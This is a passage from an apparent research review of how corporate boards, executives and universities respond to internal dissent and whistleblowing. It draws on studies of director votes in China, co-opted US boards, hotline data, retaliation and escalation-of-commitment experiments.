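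A study of independent directors in China compared directors on the same board who voted on the same proposal, so differences between companies can't explain the result. In these split votes, a director had a 34% chance of dissenting on average, and the chance was about five percentage points lower for directors in their first term. Chinese law limits independent directors to two three-year terms at a company, so only first-term directors need management's goodwill to stay on. Dissenters were reappointed less often (44.6%) than colleagues who had voted yes (55.6%).

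Second-term directors dissented more, which is unusually direct evidence of capture through appointment. Their greater experience might have made them better at spotting problems, but the difference remained after the researchers accounted for each director's years in the industry. Directors dissented less if they had gone to university, worked or served in the army with the chairman, chief executive or ultimate owner, or came from the same province as him. Directors who ran other companies also dissented less, and lawyers dissented most.

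Some directors have a career reason to object. Jiang and colleagues found that directors dissented more often if they had more favourable or neutral press coverage or held more board seats elsewhere. Younger directors also dissented more, but only among those who already had a reputation to protect. Among directors with press coverage, those ten years older were 22.5 percentage points less likely to dissent, compared with an average of 45.6%. Dissenters later gained more seats at other companies, and regulators were less likely to punish them when their company broke the rules.

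That reward is in dispute. *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?*, another study of Chinese directors, concludes that investors value vigilant directors but that they tend to lose board seats in the long run, possibly because companies prefer lax directors. Fear of punishment may be a more dependable motive. *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties* finds that Chinese independent directors vote against management more often after a regulator penalises someone in their board network for negligence, and that the effect is lasting.

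It is harder to tell whether the dissenters were right. Dissent was more common at companies to which related parties owed large sums, often a sign that controlling shareholders are taking money out, so it was not random. Share prices fell by 2.0% to 2.6% around the announcement of the vote, and banks later lent less to companies where directors had dissented. Regulators also sanctioned these companies more often, but this is weaker evidence because a dissenting vote almost always prompted an investigation. Lone objections failed 92% of the time and would have had little effect without a disclosure rule, but China's rule let investors, banks and regulators see which companies to examine.

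The comparison doesn't cover boards on which everybody agreed, and many of those may have had worse problems. Managers can also see which directors are likely to object and keep doubtful proposals away from them. That may explain why Jiang and colleagues find that first-term directors dissent less than other directors on the same board, but not in comparisons across companies.

### Directors who joined after the chief executive

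American companies do not publish directors' votes, so researchers who study their boards look mainly at dismissals of chief executives. Boards are more likely to dismiss a chief executive after the share price has done badly, and a weak link between the two suggests a lenient board. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) measured how this link changes with the share of directors who were "co-opted", meaning they joined after the current chief executive took office. It covered the 1,500 or so large, medium and small companies in the S&P indexes from 1996 to 2010. On average, 69% of directors counted as independent, yet 47% were co-opted.

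The average board had about ten members, roughly five of whom had joined under the current chief executive. The link between poor returns and dismissal was almost two-thirds weaker on a board where eight had done so than on the average board, and it nearly disappeared where all ten had. Chief executives with co-opted boards also earned more, but their pay was no more closely tied to the share price. The proportion of independent directors explained little of these differences. Independent directors who had joined under the chief executive behaved much like other co-opted directors.

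The result rests on few dismissals, because only about 2.5% of the chief executives were forced out in a given year. Coles and colleagues compared each company with itself over time. This removes lasting differences between companies but drops companies that never forced out a chief executive, leaving 2,152 of some 18,000 yearly observations. They also counted a departure as forced if the chief executive was under 60, which would include people who left for a better job and miss those aged 60 or over whom the board dismissed.

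The effect could also have an innocent explanation. A chief executive who has lasted ten years will have a mostly co-opted board and a long record, and the long record should make directors worry less about one bad year. To test this, Coles and colleagues removed the part of co-option that length of service could predict. The effect remained, though its statistical support was marginal in one of the two versions of the test.

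The same data also provide a test of reputational commitment, which implies that directors who helped choose the chief executive should be the slowest to dismiss her. Coles and colleagues found instead that boards responded more strongly to poor performance when they had more independent directors who predated the chief executive. That counts against commitment as the main reason boards keep failing executives. But share prices are public, and the model by Kanodia and his co-authors predicts such persistence only while the evidence is private, as a confidential staff report would be.

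A change in stock exchange rules provides better evidence of cause and effect. After the collapse of Enron and other companies, the two main American exchanges required listed companies to have a majority of independent directors and to leave nominations to a committee made up entirely of them. Many companies already met these rules and could serve as a comparison group. Guo and Masulis (2013), in *Board Structure and Monitoring*, followed 1,231 companies from 1996 to 2009 and asked what happened when performance fell from the top quarter of the range to the bottom quarter.

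Before the rules, such a fall raised the chance of dismissal by 1.5 percentage points at companies without a mostly independent board. After the rules, the increase grew by 2.4 points more at these companies than at those that had complied all along. Introducing an independent nominating committee had a similar effect, adding 2.0 points to a base of 1.7, even at companies that already had an independent board. The change was larger where the chief executive had sat on the committee. Making the audit and pay committees independent had no detectable effect on dismissals.

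The two studies reached nearly opposite conclusions about the same rules. Companies that had to add independent directors added them under the current chief executive, so the rules also made boards more co-opted. Coles and colleagues used this to test their theory, and report results mostly consistent with weaker oversight. Guo and Masulis found stronger oversight at the companies that the rules forced to change. The researchers built their comparisons differently, and with so few dismissals in either sample, modest differences in method could affect the results. The findings on nominating committees suggest another reason. A director's loyalty depends partly on whether the chief executive helped choose her, so her joining date is only a rough guide to it.

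More recent work on co-option mostly suggests capture. *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (Miah and Hasan, 2025) reports that co-opted boards adopt more defences against takeovers. These defences protect the chief executive from hostile buyers, who are among the few outsiders able to remove an executive the board won't dismiss. The paper also finds that the harm was smaller where governance was otherwise good and where the board and management had more women.

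### Friends and classmates

Stock exchanges treat a director as independent if he has no financial or family tie to the chief executive or the company. Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, used a stricter definition that also ruled out social ties. In the hundred largest American companies from 1996 to 2005, they looked for directors who shared a university, military service, home region, academic discipline or industry with the chief executive.

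In 2000, ten of the thirteen directors of the drug distributor Cardinal Health were independent in the usual sense. One of the ten came from the chief executive's home town, had attended the same university and had given the chief executive's son a job. Hwang and Kim did not count him or four others with social ties to the chief executive as independent, which left five independent directors. Across their whole sample, 87% of boards had an independent majority under the usual definition and 62% under theirs.

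Hwang and Kim found that conventional board independence made no significant difference to the chief executive's pay. When the board was also socially independent, pay was about $3.3 million lower, against an average of $12.8 million, and poor performance was more closely linked to dismissal. They considered whether complex companies need both friendlier boards and better-paid executives, but the extra pay was followed by worse results, which is hard to explain if the companies were paying for talent. Their measure of social ties is crude, because two people from the same region who studied the same subject may never have met, and some close friends have no such background in common.

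In *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance* (2012), Fracassi and Tate recorded more specific connections between directors and chief executives: shared outside boards, previous employers, clubs, charities, and attendance at the same school at the same time. They studied 2,083 large and mid-sized American companies between 2000 and 2007. Companies with more powerful chief executives were more likely to appoint connected directors. The chief executives may have wanted lenient overseers, or they may have known good candidates.

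Fracassi and Tate studied directors who died or retired, since those departures usually have little to do with how the company is doing. The company's value rose when a director connected to the chief executive left, relative to when an unconnected director left. Companies with many connected directors also bought other companies more often, and the average bid cost their shareholders $473 million, $354 million more than at other companies. The losses occurred mainly where shareholders had weak rights. A retirement can still follow a quarrel over strategy, but such quarrels could explain the result only if they led to retirement more often among connected directors.

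Studies of acquisitions disagree. *Social Networks, Risk Taking, and Firm Value* (Lee, 2012) used American companies from 2000 to 2010, an overlapping period, and found that ties between directors and the chief executive made companies less likely to make acquisitions. The conclusion about acquisitions seems to depend on which of many possible definitions of a social tie researchers use. The findings on pay and dismissal depend less on the definition because they directly concern the chief executive's interests.

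Fracassi and Tate found that boards had many more independent directors after the listing-rule reforms, but that the share of directors with connections to the chief executive did not change significantly.

### The people who work for the chief executive

An employee's warning usually passes through senior executives before any director sees it, so the executives' loyalties matter as well as the directors'. *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud* (Khanna, Kim and Lu, 2015) studied both groups at 2,736 American companies from 1996 to 2006, using regulators' cases and shareholder lawsuits to identify fraud.

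*CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud (Digest Summary)* (Long, 2015) reports that fraud was 20% more likely at a company where the chief executive had appointed all four of the other top executives than at one where he had appointed none, and 12% less likely to come to light. Where all the directors had been appointed during his tenure, fraud was 19% more likely and 14% less likely to come to light. When fraud at these companies did come to light, the chief executive was also less likely to lose his job.

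Nobody can count frauds that stayed hidden, so separate estimates of the likelihood of committing fraud and of escaping detection depend on the statistical model. A chief executive planning a fraud may also appoint accomplices, in which case the appointments are part of the scheme and do not cause it. Either way, an employee who reports the fraud to senior executives is reporting it to people who owe their jobs to the chief executive. Long notes that the big accounting frauds in the sample began before the 2002 reforms and may be less relevant to companies today.

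Khanna and colleagues found no significant effect from shared schools, clubs or previous employers, which is hard to reconcile with the research on friendship. An earlier study, summarised by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2010), found that educational and social ties between directors and the chief executive made fraud more likely, while having worked together elsewhere made it less likely, particularly if both had been executives. Former colleagues may know each other's habits well enough to notice when something is wrong. After the 2002 reforms, only the benefit of having worked together remained significant. Being appointed by a chief executive therefore seems to create dependence more reliably than having gone to the same school.

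Rules that apply only to the board can push this dependence elsewhere. Kim and Lu (2016), in *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?*, found that companies forced to make their boards more independent ended up with top executives who had closer connections to the chief executive, through appointments and old social ties. This did not happen at companies where the new independent directors were friends of the chief executive. Chief executives seem to have wanted allies and placed them wherever the rules allowed. A strict board may therefore be no better informed than a friendly one if all its information comes through executives loyal to the chief executive.

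Landier, Sauvagnat, Sraer and Thesmar (2013), in *Bottom-Up Corporate Governance*, studied the opposite case, executives who had joined the company before the chief executive took over. These executives do not owe him their jobs, and he needs their cooperation. Companies with fewer of them were less profitable and did worse for shareholders after large acquisitions, even when the researchers controlled for board independence. They interpret this as a check from below, in line with the model in *Optimal Dissent in Organizations*. But poor results may instead be the reason few such executives remain, because a board that hires an outsider to rescue a failing company usually expects him to replace the old team.

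### How much boards dislike dismissing a chief executive

In the recall example, the more a director stood to lose personally by opposing the chief executive, the more evidence she needed before acting. *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (Taylor 2010) tried to measure that reluctance in dollars across American companies. In Taylor's model, a board learns about a chief executive's ability from the company's profits and dismisses him once a replacement looks better by more than the cost of the change. To produce as few dismissals as companies report, that cost would have to be at least $200 million for an average company. Taylor attributed most of it to the entrenchment of chief executives, and only a minor part to real costs for shareholders, such as disruption and severance pay.

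Taylor's estimate of boards' reluctance to dismiss executives depends on counting dismissals correctly. If boards remove more executives than the record shows, they may be less reluctant than the estimate implies. In Taylor's data, 17% of departures were recorded as forced. Jenter and Lewellen (2021), in *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover*, ignored the official reasons and estimated that between 38% and 55% of departures would not have happened if the company had been doing well. Some of those executives will have chosen to leave a struggling company, but the gap is large enough to suggest that boards push out many people without saying so.

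The Israeli minutes show how this can happen. One young chief executive was good at starting projects but poor at running the company day to day. As the operating figures got worse, he stopped reporting them to the board. After many months, the directors agreed among themselves that he was the wrong person, and several told him so. He found a good job elsewhere, and the company announced his new position and thanked him for his contribution. Four of the eleven companies changed their chief executive or began to do so during the year that Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied. In at least two of those cases, the chief executive's departure could have passed for voluntary but was not.

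Staff at that company might reasonably have concluded that the board was ignoring the problem. Boards that act quietly spare everyone embarrassment, but they also make dissent look more futile than it is. The board was still slow, and its directors should have asked about the missing figures long before they reached their conclusion.

### The case for friendly boards

These findings do not prove that companies would do better with stricter boards. Adams and Ferreira's theory of friendly boards predicts that executives will share more with directors they trust, and some evidence fits it. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* links co-opted directors, especially independent ones, to more innovation. Like Coles and colleagues, it finds a weaker link between performance and dismissal at these companies, but it treats this as an advantage because research projects often fail, and an executive who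 expects to be dismissed after one bad year will avoid them.

Kim and Lu found something similar among executives. Closer ties between the chief executive and other top managers were associated with better operating performance, but only at companies that outsiders would find hard to learn about. Trust inside a company seems to be worth more when outsiders can't easily see what is going on, which is also when a cover-up is easiest.

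Formally independent directors have a poor record of raising company performance. Fracassi and Tate found no significant relationship between the share of independent directors and a company's value until they reclassified those with ties to the chief executive as insiders. They also cite earlier studies that found no benefit, even after allowing for the tendency of struggling companies to appoint more independent directors. The usual definition of independence may include too many friends of the chief executive. Alternatively, directors without such ties may know too little about the business to be effective, which would make information asymmetry the bigger problem.

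Average company performance only partly shows how well a board handles internal dissent. A lenient board may help a company produce patents and still be a bad judge of an engineer's report that a product is dangerous. Such reports are rare, and a board could mishandle every one for years without visibly affecting profits. Research on fraud is more relevant because it concerns hidden wrongdoing that somebody inside the company usually knows about. In that research, the appointments chief executives make do appear to matter.

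### When professors vote against the president

American universities have a closer equivalent to the staff petition in the vote of no confidence that faculty members sometimes hold on their president. The vote has no legal force because only the trustees can remove a president. In March 2005, Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences voted 218 to 185 that it lacked confidence in Lawrence Summers. The governing board stood by him, but he announced his resignation eleven months later, a week before the same faculty was due to vote again.

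At West Virginia University, faculty voted 797 to 100 against Gordon Gee in September 2023, during a dispute over deep cuts to academic programmes. The governing board backed him, and he stayed until 2025, when he had already planned to leave. The margin was far larger than at Harvard, but the vote had much less effect. Gee could argue that the university had to close a budget deficit, and the board had approved the cuts, so it could not have found against him without also finding against its own members.

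Trustees' statements of support are a poor guide to whether a president will stay, because a board will issue one whether it intends to keep the president or wants a few months to find a successor. Departures are a better measure, but they are still ambiguous. Presidents who face faculty no-confidence votes often have financial trouble or a scandal as well, and some would have left anyway. A fair test would compare them with presidents in similar trouble whose faculty did not vote.

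Unlike most staff, tenured professors risk little by voting no confidence in a president, so fear of retaliation silences fewer of them. But the low risk also makes each vote weaker evidence for the board. Professors usually vote on the president as a whole, and trustees can't verify a loss of confidence as they could a report of falsified accounts.

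## Records of whistleblowing and internal reports

Lawsuits, hotline records and employees' share purchases give some idea of how much staff know and how employers respond to those who speak up.

### What employees know

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, asked who first exposed alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits and left out weak ones, including any that judges dismissed or companies settled for under $3 million. For each of the remaining 216 cases, they read about 800 news articles to find out who had set off the revelation. They sometimes disagreed with the press about who that was. For example, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with exposing Enron, rather than Sherron Watkins, whom the media called the Enron whistleblower.

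Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies. The true share for employees is probably higher, because a fraud that an employee secretly reported to a journalist would have been credited to the media. Unlike auditors, who have to look for fraud, employees come across it in their ordinary work.

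Employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. Unless health care workers are better at noticing fraud, many employees in other industries evidently know of frauds that they don't report.

Like the inquiries that follow disasters, the sample leaves out cases where a board acted on a warning early enough to stop the fraud quietly.

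Employees also reveal what they know without meaning to raise an alarm. Campbell and Shang (2021), in *Tone at the Bottom*, studied employer reviews on Glassdoor. They reasoned that many employees know about wrongdoing and the controls and culture that allow it, so they used statistical methods to find phrases in the reviews associated with misconduct. According to the abstract of the published version, the resulting measures were useful for judging a company's risk of misconduct.

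CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction* describes research in which employees' ratings of their companies fell by a fifth of a standard deviation while financial misconduct was under way. The fall was concentrated among older employees, people working in the state where the company had its headquarters, and people more likely to be managers. Because these employees were the most likely to have seen signs of misconduct, the pattern suggests that knowledge of it contributed to the lower ratings, though unhappy workplaces might also produce both bad reviews and bad conduct.

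Many American companies let staff buy shares through a purchase plan, usually at a discount. Babenko and Sen (2016), in *Do Nonexecutive Employees Have Valuable Information*, found that companies in the top quarter for share purchases by lower-level employees outperformed those in the bottom quarter by 10% over the following year. NCEO's *New Research on ESPPs*, which describes an earlier version of the study, put the average contribution at about $1,630 per employee a year. Purchases that small are unlikely to have moved share prices by themselves. *Inside the Firm*, a 2025 dissertation, reports that investors reacted better to a takeover when ordinary employees of the target company had been buying more of its shares.

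As a group, then, staff seem to know things about their companies that investors don't. But this is of limited use to a board, because a pattern that holds across hundreds of companies may not hold at a particular one. Directors also can't tell from a falling Glassdoor score which practice to stop, while a hotline report can be specific.

### Why more reports can be a good sign

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after Enron's collapse, requires listed American companies to give staff a confidential and anonymous way to report concerns about accounting. Most offer a hotline, which can be a telephone line, a web form or an e-mail address. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied records from the reporting systems of more than 900 companies and summarised their draft in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) on the CLS Blue Sky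 Blog. In *Whistleblower Hotlines* (2019), Pelletier described the data as nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 companies.

Companies that used their internal reporting systems more had less legal trouble later. When use was one standard deviation higher, a company had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences grew to 6.9% and 20.4%. According to U4, an anti-corruption resource centre, the version Stubben and Welch published in 2020 also links more reports to fewer and smaller government fines.

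The number of reports depends on how many problems a company has and how willing its staff are to report them. Suppose one company has 100 problems and its staff report 20% of them, while another has 40 problems and its staff report 80%. The first company receives 20 reports and the second receives 32. A board that looked only at the totals would worry about the wrong company. Managers at the company with more reports also have a better chance of fixing problems before anyone sues.

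Well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons, so the figures don't prove that hotlines prevent litigation. But if reports mainly reflected how serious a company's problems were, companies with more reports should have faced more lawsuits. Stubben and Welch also found no sign that heavier use of internal reporting systems led to more complaints to regulators.

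Companies used their hotlines less when their accounts showed more signs of earnings management (adjusting reported profits to look better) or when their managers had stronger protections against shareholders. Capture would produce this pattern, because executives who are hard to remove can more safely neglect a channel that might embarrass them. In *Research*, an article for NAVEX, which sells hotline systems, Stubben and Welch wrote that many executive teams had a stated goal of zero reports. A company can meet that goal by not telling its staff about the hotline.

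### Trying the hotlines out

In *Paper Versus Practice*, Soltes (2020) tested hotlines at nearly 250 large and mid-sized American companies by sending four invented enquiries, about bribery, manipulated accounts, harassment and discrimination. A fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected telephone line or an e-mail address that bounced messages back. About 10% didn't respond in time.

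*The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018), an earlier draft, describes some of the obstacles to reporting. One company's supposedly anonymous hotline accepted e-mails only from employees' company accounts. At another company, the woman who answered the telephone told Soltes he had the wrong number. She later used caller ID to call him back, said the number had been right, and offered to take an anonymous report. In all, 13% of the companies explicitly discouraged anonymity, and those with more recent regulatory violations were more likely to do so. One respectable reason to discourage anonymity is that investigators can work faster if they know whom to ask.

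The high response rate is evidence against the common complaint that companies set up hotlines only for show. But Soltes did not continue the correspondence after his first message, so the rate does not show whether companies investigate reports after replying promptly. He quotes an audit manager at ADT, a home security company, who wrote that the company received more than 100 allegations of fraud a year and that nobody investigated them adequately before 2014. More than seven calls over two years could have led ADT to one theft scheme, which cost it over $100,000. A proper response to the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000. At the bank Wells Fargo, officers took no action after numerous hotline reports that staff were opening fake customer accounts.

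Employees who complain to a regulator have usually tried their employer first. Soltes cites an SEC figure that 83% of people reporting to its whistleblower hotline had already raised the matter internally. The figure doesn't show how often internal reports fail, because people whose employers fixed the problem had no reason to contact the SEC.

Some internal tips do have consequences for top executives. The D&O Diary's *An Important and Enduring SOX Legacy* (2025) describes a hotline tip at the chemicals company Chemours that led to a federal investigation and the departure of both the chief executive and the chief financial officer. The company said its internal review found no material misstatements in its accounts. A tip can therefore lead to a chief executive's departure even if the published accounts turn out to be broadly right.

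### What a substantiation rate can show

The substantiation rate is the share of investigated reports that investigators uphold in whole or in part. The largest set of figures comes from NAVEX, which sells hotline and case-management systems and so has a commercial interest in showing that hotlines produce useful reports. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. The median organisation upheld 44% of the allegations it investigated.

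At that rate, a board has no good reason to presume that a report is baseless. But the rate is weak evidence of how often executives are wrong, because nearly half of all reports concerned workplace conduct, such as rudeness or harassment, and executives may be happy to uphold a complaint about a rude supervisor. Only 0.69% of reports concerned the quality or safety of a product.

A report that an investigation fails to uphold may still be true. NAVEX defines "unsubstantiated" reports as those that prove inaccurate, and leaves reports with "insufficient information" out of the substantiation rate. This distinction is sensible, but it depends on investigators applying it consistently. If they uphold 35 of 100 reports, show that 25 are wrong and can't settle the other 40, the rate is 58% when those 40 are left out, but 35% when they are recorded as unsubstantiated.

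The rate also depends on who investigates. The table below uses invented figures and assumes that every company investigates 100 reports. Careful investigators uphold 80% of true reports, protective ones uphold 40%, and both uphold 5% of false ones.

| Investigators | True reports | True reports upheld | False reports upheld | Substantiation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60 | 48 | 2 | 50% |
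| Protective of management | 60 | 24 | 2 | 26% |
| Careful | 28 | 22 | 4 | 26% |

The last two companies have the same substantiation rate, though staff are usually right at one and usually wrong at the other. Executives who control investigations can therefore produce a low rate and cite it as proof that staff complain without cause. A board could check whether the rejected reports were wrong by having outsiders reinvestigate a random sample of them.

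A high rate of upheld reports can also be misleading. If staff are so afraid that they report only with overwhelming proof, investigators will uphold most reports, but the board will miss every warning from less certain staff.

In NAVEX's figures, which pool all organisations, investigators seem more likely to uphold the kinds of report that are easier to prove. They upheld 83% of reports of an imminent threat, 74% of reports of misused company assets and 69% of reports about product quality and safety, but only 32% of discrimination reports. Investigators can inspect a product or count missing stock, whereas a discrimination case may depend on what a manager was thinking. The rate for accounting reports fell from 61% in 2024 to 46% in 2025. Employees probably did not become that much worse at spotting accounting problems in a year, so a more plausible cause is a change in how organisations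 investigated or classified the reports, or in which organisations supplied data.

Organisations upheld 34% of anonymous reports and 50% of those from people who gave their names. Some anonymous reporters may be careless because nobody can hold them to account. Investigators also find it harder to question them, and at the median organisation only 31% of anonymous reporters returned to the system to follow up. Directors may contribute to the problem too. University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010) describes an experiment with 83 audit committee members, which showed that they can investigate anonymous allegations too little. Employees accusing someone powerful have the most reason to stay anonymous, so they are the most likely to suffer from this.

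Organisations don't always act on the reports they uphold. NAVEX found that they took no action on 13.7% of upheld reports, and that the share was 35.9% at organisations with fewer than 2,500 employees.

### Retaliation and exposure

Investigators upheld only 16% of retaliation reports, the lowest share of any type in NAVEX's data. These reports usually accuse a manager or someone else with power over the reporter, so management has more reason to protect the accused than in a case of petty theft. Upholding them also requires proof of motive, which is hard to get.

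Management's control of investigations seems to be only part of the explanation, because a federal agency that does not answer to the executives also upheld few complaints. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration handles retaliation complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley. Between 2006 and 2016, it dismissed 66% of them, and only 20% ended well for the employee. These figures are only roughly comparable with those from companies' internal investigations, because the agency applies a legal test that a company's own investigators need not use.

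Whistleblowers describe retaliation far more often. In 82% of the fraud cases with a named employee whistleblower that Dyck and colleagues studied, the employee allegedly lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly altered. Many said, "If I had to do it over again, I wouldn't". These are the employees' own accounts, and they come from only about 20 cases, because employees exposed at most 37 of the 216 frauds and the whistleblower stayed unnamed in 45% of those. Some may also have gone public because they had already lost their jobs.

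Even so, the 82% figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that organisations mainly punish people whose complaints are wrong. The sample excluded weak lawsuits, so most of these employees were probably right that there was a serious problem. Some may also have been difficult colleagues, but that probably doesn't explain why four-fifths of them were punished.

Employees' reports of retaliation err in both directions. An employee may blame retaliation for a dismissal that would have happened anyway, or never learn that retaliation was why she missed a promotion. In a 2014 survey by the law firm Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer, cited by Stubben and Welch, nearly 30% of managers said that their company actively discouraged whistleblowing. This is also self-reported, but managers have little obvious reason to exaggerate it.

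Ignoring an employee can be expensive if the allegation becomes public. *Whistle-Blowing* (Bowen, Call and Rajgopal, 2010) examined companies that employees had publicly accused of financial misdeeds. According to its abstract, share prices fell by an average of 2.8% relative to the market over five days, and by 7.3% when the allegation concerned earnings management. For a company worth $5 billion, a 2.8% fall is $140 million. The price figures came from 81 companies named in press reports, according to the University of Georgia, where one of the researchers worked. There was also some evidence of weak share performance into a third year.

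The accused companies were also more likely to restate their accounts later, conceding that the earlier figures were wrong, which suggests that investors were reacting to more than bad publicity. The press probably picked the more serious and credible allegations, so an average complaint would have less effect. Still, an employee who has a credible story and is willing to tell it publicly has considerable leverage over a board if the board learns of the complaint in time.

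### Warning of something that has not happened

Nearly all of these records concern misconduct, where investigators can usually identify an event and a rule against it. An engineer who warns that a product may fail next year has a judgement about probability and perhaps some test results. Nobody has broken a rule, and there may be nothing yet for investigators to substantiate.

Suppose that 20 teams each warn of a 15% chance that their product will fail, and that they are right about the odds. On average, three of the products will fail. If the company counts a warning as substantiated only when the product fails, it will record a substantiation rate of about 15% and may conclude that its engineers are alarmist. But at the 10% threshold from the earlier recall example, the board should have acted on all 20 warnings. At $10 million each, the recalls would have cost $200 million and prevented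 an average of $300 million in losses.

The company also has to decide before it knows the outcome, and if it acts, it may never learn whether the product would have failed. A board that heeds a good warning can end up with an expensive recall and no visible disaster to justify it. Executives who opposed the recall can then say they were right.

Outsiders can still check whether the tests behind a warning took place, whether the engineer read the results correctly and whether other competent people arrive at a similar estimate. But their own estimate will usually be a range, and executives can defend the low end of it without lying. An executive who denies a theft may later have to explain the missing money, but one who calls a 15% risk unlikely is telling the truth, and the disagreement may be over how much risk the company should accept. This makes it harder to tell a biased board from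 a fair one that tolerates more risk than its engineers do.

Organisations can disagree about conduct that has not yet happened, even where rules exist. One of the enquiries in Soltes's field test described a city council member who wanted to use the company's parking lot for his child's school, and who could influence future zoning decisions affecting the company. Most companies asked for more information. Of the 46 that answered outright, 52% said that the arrangement was acceptable and 47% said that it was not. Companies have long had policies on favours to officials. They would probably disagree more about a new technical hazard that no policy covers.

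An organisation can make some warnings easier to check by setting a limit in advance. If it has promised not to sell a product that fails more than one test in a thousand, an employee who finds three failures in a thousand can report a breach of that promise. Investigators then only have to confirm the test results, not decide how likely a disaster is.

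## Experiments on commitment, bad news and speaking up

When a board rejects a warning, researchers can seldom tell from its records whether the directors were loyal to the chief executive, poorly informed or defending a decision of their own. Experimenters can vary one of these conditions and keep the others fixed. But their participants are mostly students and people recruited online, who may not behave as directors would.

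### Putting more money into a bad choice

The best-known test of commitment is Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). About 240 business students each played the finance chief of a company with falling profits. Some chose which of two product divisions would get $10 million for development, while others read that someone else had made the choice. All then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or kept losing money. They then divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Students who had picked a division that went on to fail gave it about $13 million, while those who had inherited the failing choice gave it about $9 million. If directors behave the same way, those who appointed a struggling chief executive will give her more chances than those who inherited her.

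Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers repeated the task with 365 Polish speakers and found no such effect (*Economics and Business Review*, 2021). Participants gave somewhat more to whichever division was doing well, regardless of who had made the first decision. The sample was 50% larger than Staw's and had an 80% chance of detecting even a fairly small effect. But Staw had asked the students who made the first decision to justify it briefly, and Białek and colleagues left that step out. People may feel more bound by a choice they have had to defend. Boards usually explain an appointment, so Staw's version may be closer to their situation.

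Other attempts have had mixed results. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, used the standard methods of experimental economics and found that people reacted differently to bad news when they were responsible for the investment and when the news came with a financial loss. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support for Staw. The entry for *Knee-deep in the big muddy* in FORRT's replication catalogue lists one mixed result and one failure.

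*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, a meta-analysis by Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012), identified personal responsibility as one of the factors that make people persist. But a meta-analysis can overstate an effect if researchers who found no effect didn't publish. Responsibility probably matters under some conditions, but its effect seems too unreliable to explain why oversight bodies generally back executives.

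Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009) proposed that people stick with a choice because they preferred it in the first place, not necessarily out of pride. Someone who picks the consumer division presumably thinks it is the better investment, whereas someone who inherits that choice might have picked the other division. Similarly, a director who chose a chief executive over three rivals had reasons for her choice, and may sensibly want more evidence before changing her mind. It would be fairer to compare her with a director who inherited the chief executive but would have made the same choice.

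People may also persist with a decision because others admire persistence. In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner ran three preregistered experiments with 3,888 people in total. Observers entrusted 29% more money to decision makers who had stuck with their course of action. If outsiders admire persistence for its own sake, publishing the evidence against a chief executive will remove only part of a board's incentive to keep her, whereas in the model by Kanodia and his co-authors it removes all of it.

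### Judging people one has hired

Directors judge a person rather than divide a budget, so the nearest parallel is Schoorman's *Escalation Bias in Performance Appraisals* (1988), a field study of 354 clerical employees in a large public organisation. Supervisors who had taken part in the decision to hire or promote an employee later gave that employee higher ratings if they had agreed with the decision and lower ratings if they had disagreed.

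Those supervisors may have been right that the employees they opposed were weaker, or may have given them less help afterwards. The laboratory experiments in *Hiring and Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluations* offer a better-controlled comparison. Managers evaluated employees they had hired, employees they had rejected but had to work with anyway, and employees assigned to them without any choice. In all four versions of the experiment, managers were biased either in favour of the people they had hired or against those they had rejected.

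The bias against rejected candidates matters when a board has split over appointing its chief executive. Directors who opposed the appointment may be the most willing to listen when staff complain about the chief executive, but they may also be too ready to believe the complaint. Staff who seek an ally among them could find a sympathetic director whose colleagues have good reason to discount her opinion.

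An independent inquiry may not fully correct a bias of this kind. In four experiments, Schultze and colleagues (2012) separated how people look for information from how they evaluate it. Participants responsible for the original decision did not search more one-sidedly than others, but they interpreted what they found as more favourable to reinvesting, which partly explained why they were more willing to continue. A board could therefore commission an honest report on the chief executive it appointed, read it in full and still be too lenient. Having directors who had no part in the appointment assess the findings would reduce this risk.

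Zorn, DeGhetto and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of hiring directors' choice-supportive bias and escalation of commitment*, apply this idea to directors, arguing that those who hired a chief executive tend to favour their own choice and that this affects pay and dismissal after poor performance. This is hard to reconcile with Coles and colleagues' finding that boards with more independent directors appointed before the chief executive reacted more strongly to poor results. Both could be right if directors whom the chief executive brought onto the board are even more lenient than those who hired him. The best judges would then be directors who neither chose the chief executive nor joined at his invitation, and after a few years most boards will have hardly any.

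### From students to directors

Students in Staw's task spent a short time on an imaginary company and lost nothing if it failed, whereas a director may have worked with the chief executive for years and publicly praised her. Real commitments should therefore be stronger than anything an experimenter can create in an hour, so a failed replication with students doesn't show that directors are immune. But directors also have months to think, advisers to consult and colleagues who can disagree with them, which should weaken the effect. The student experiments can't show which difference matters more.

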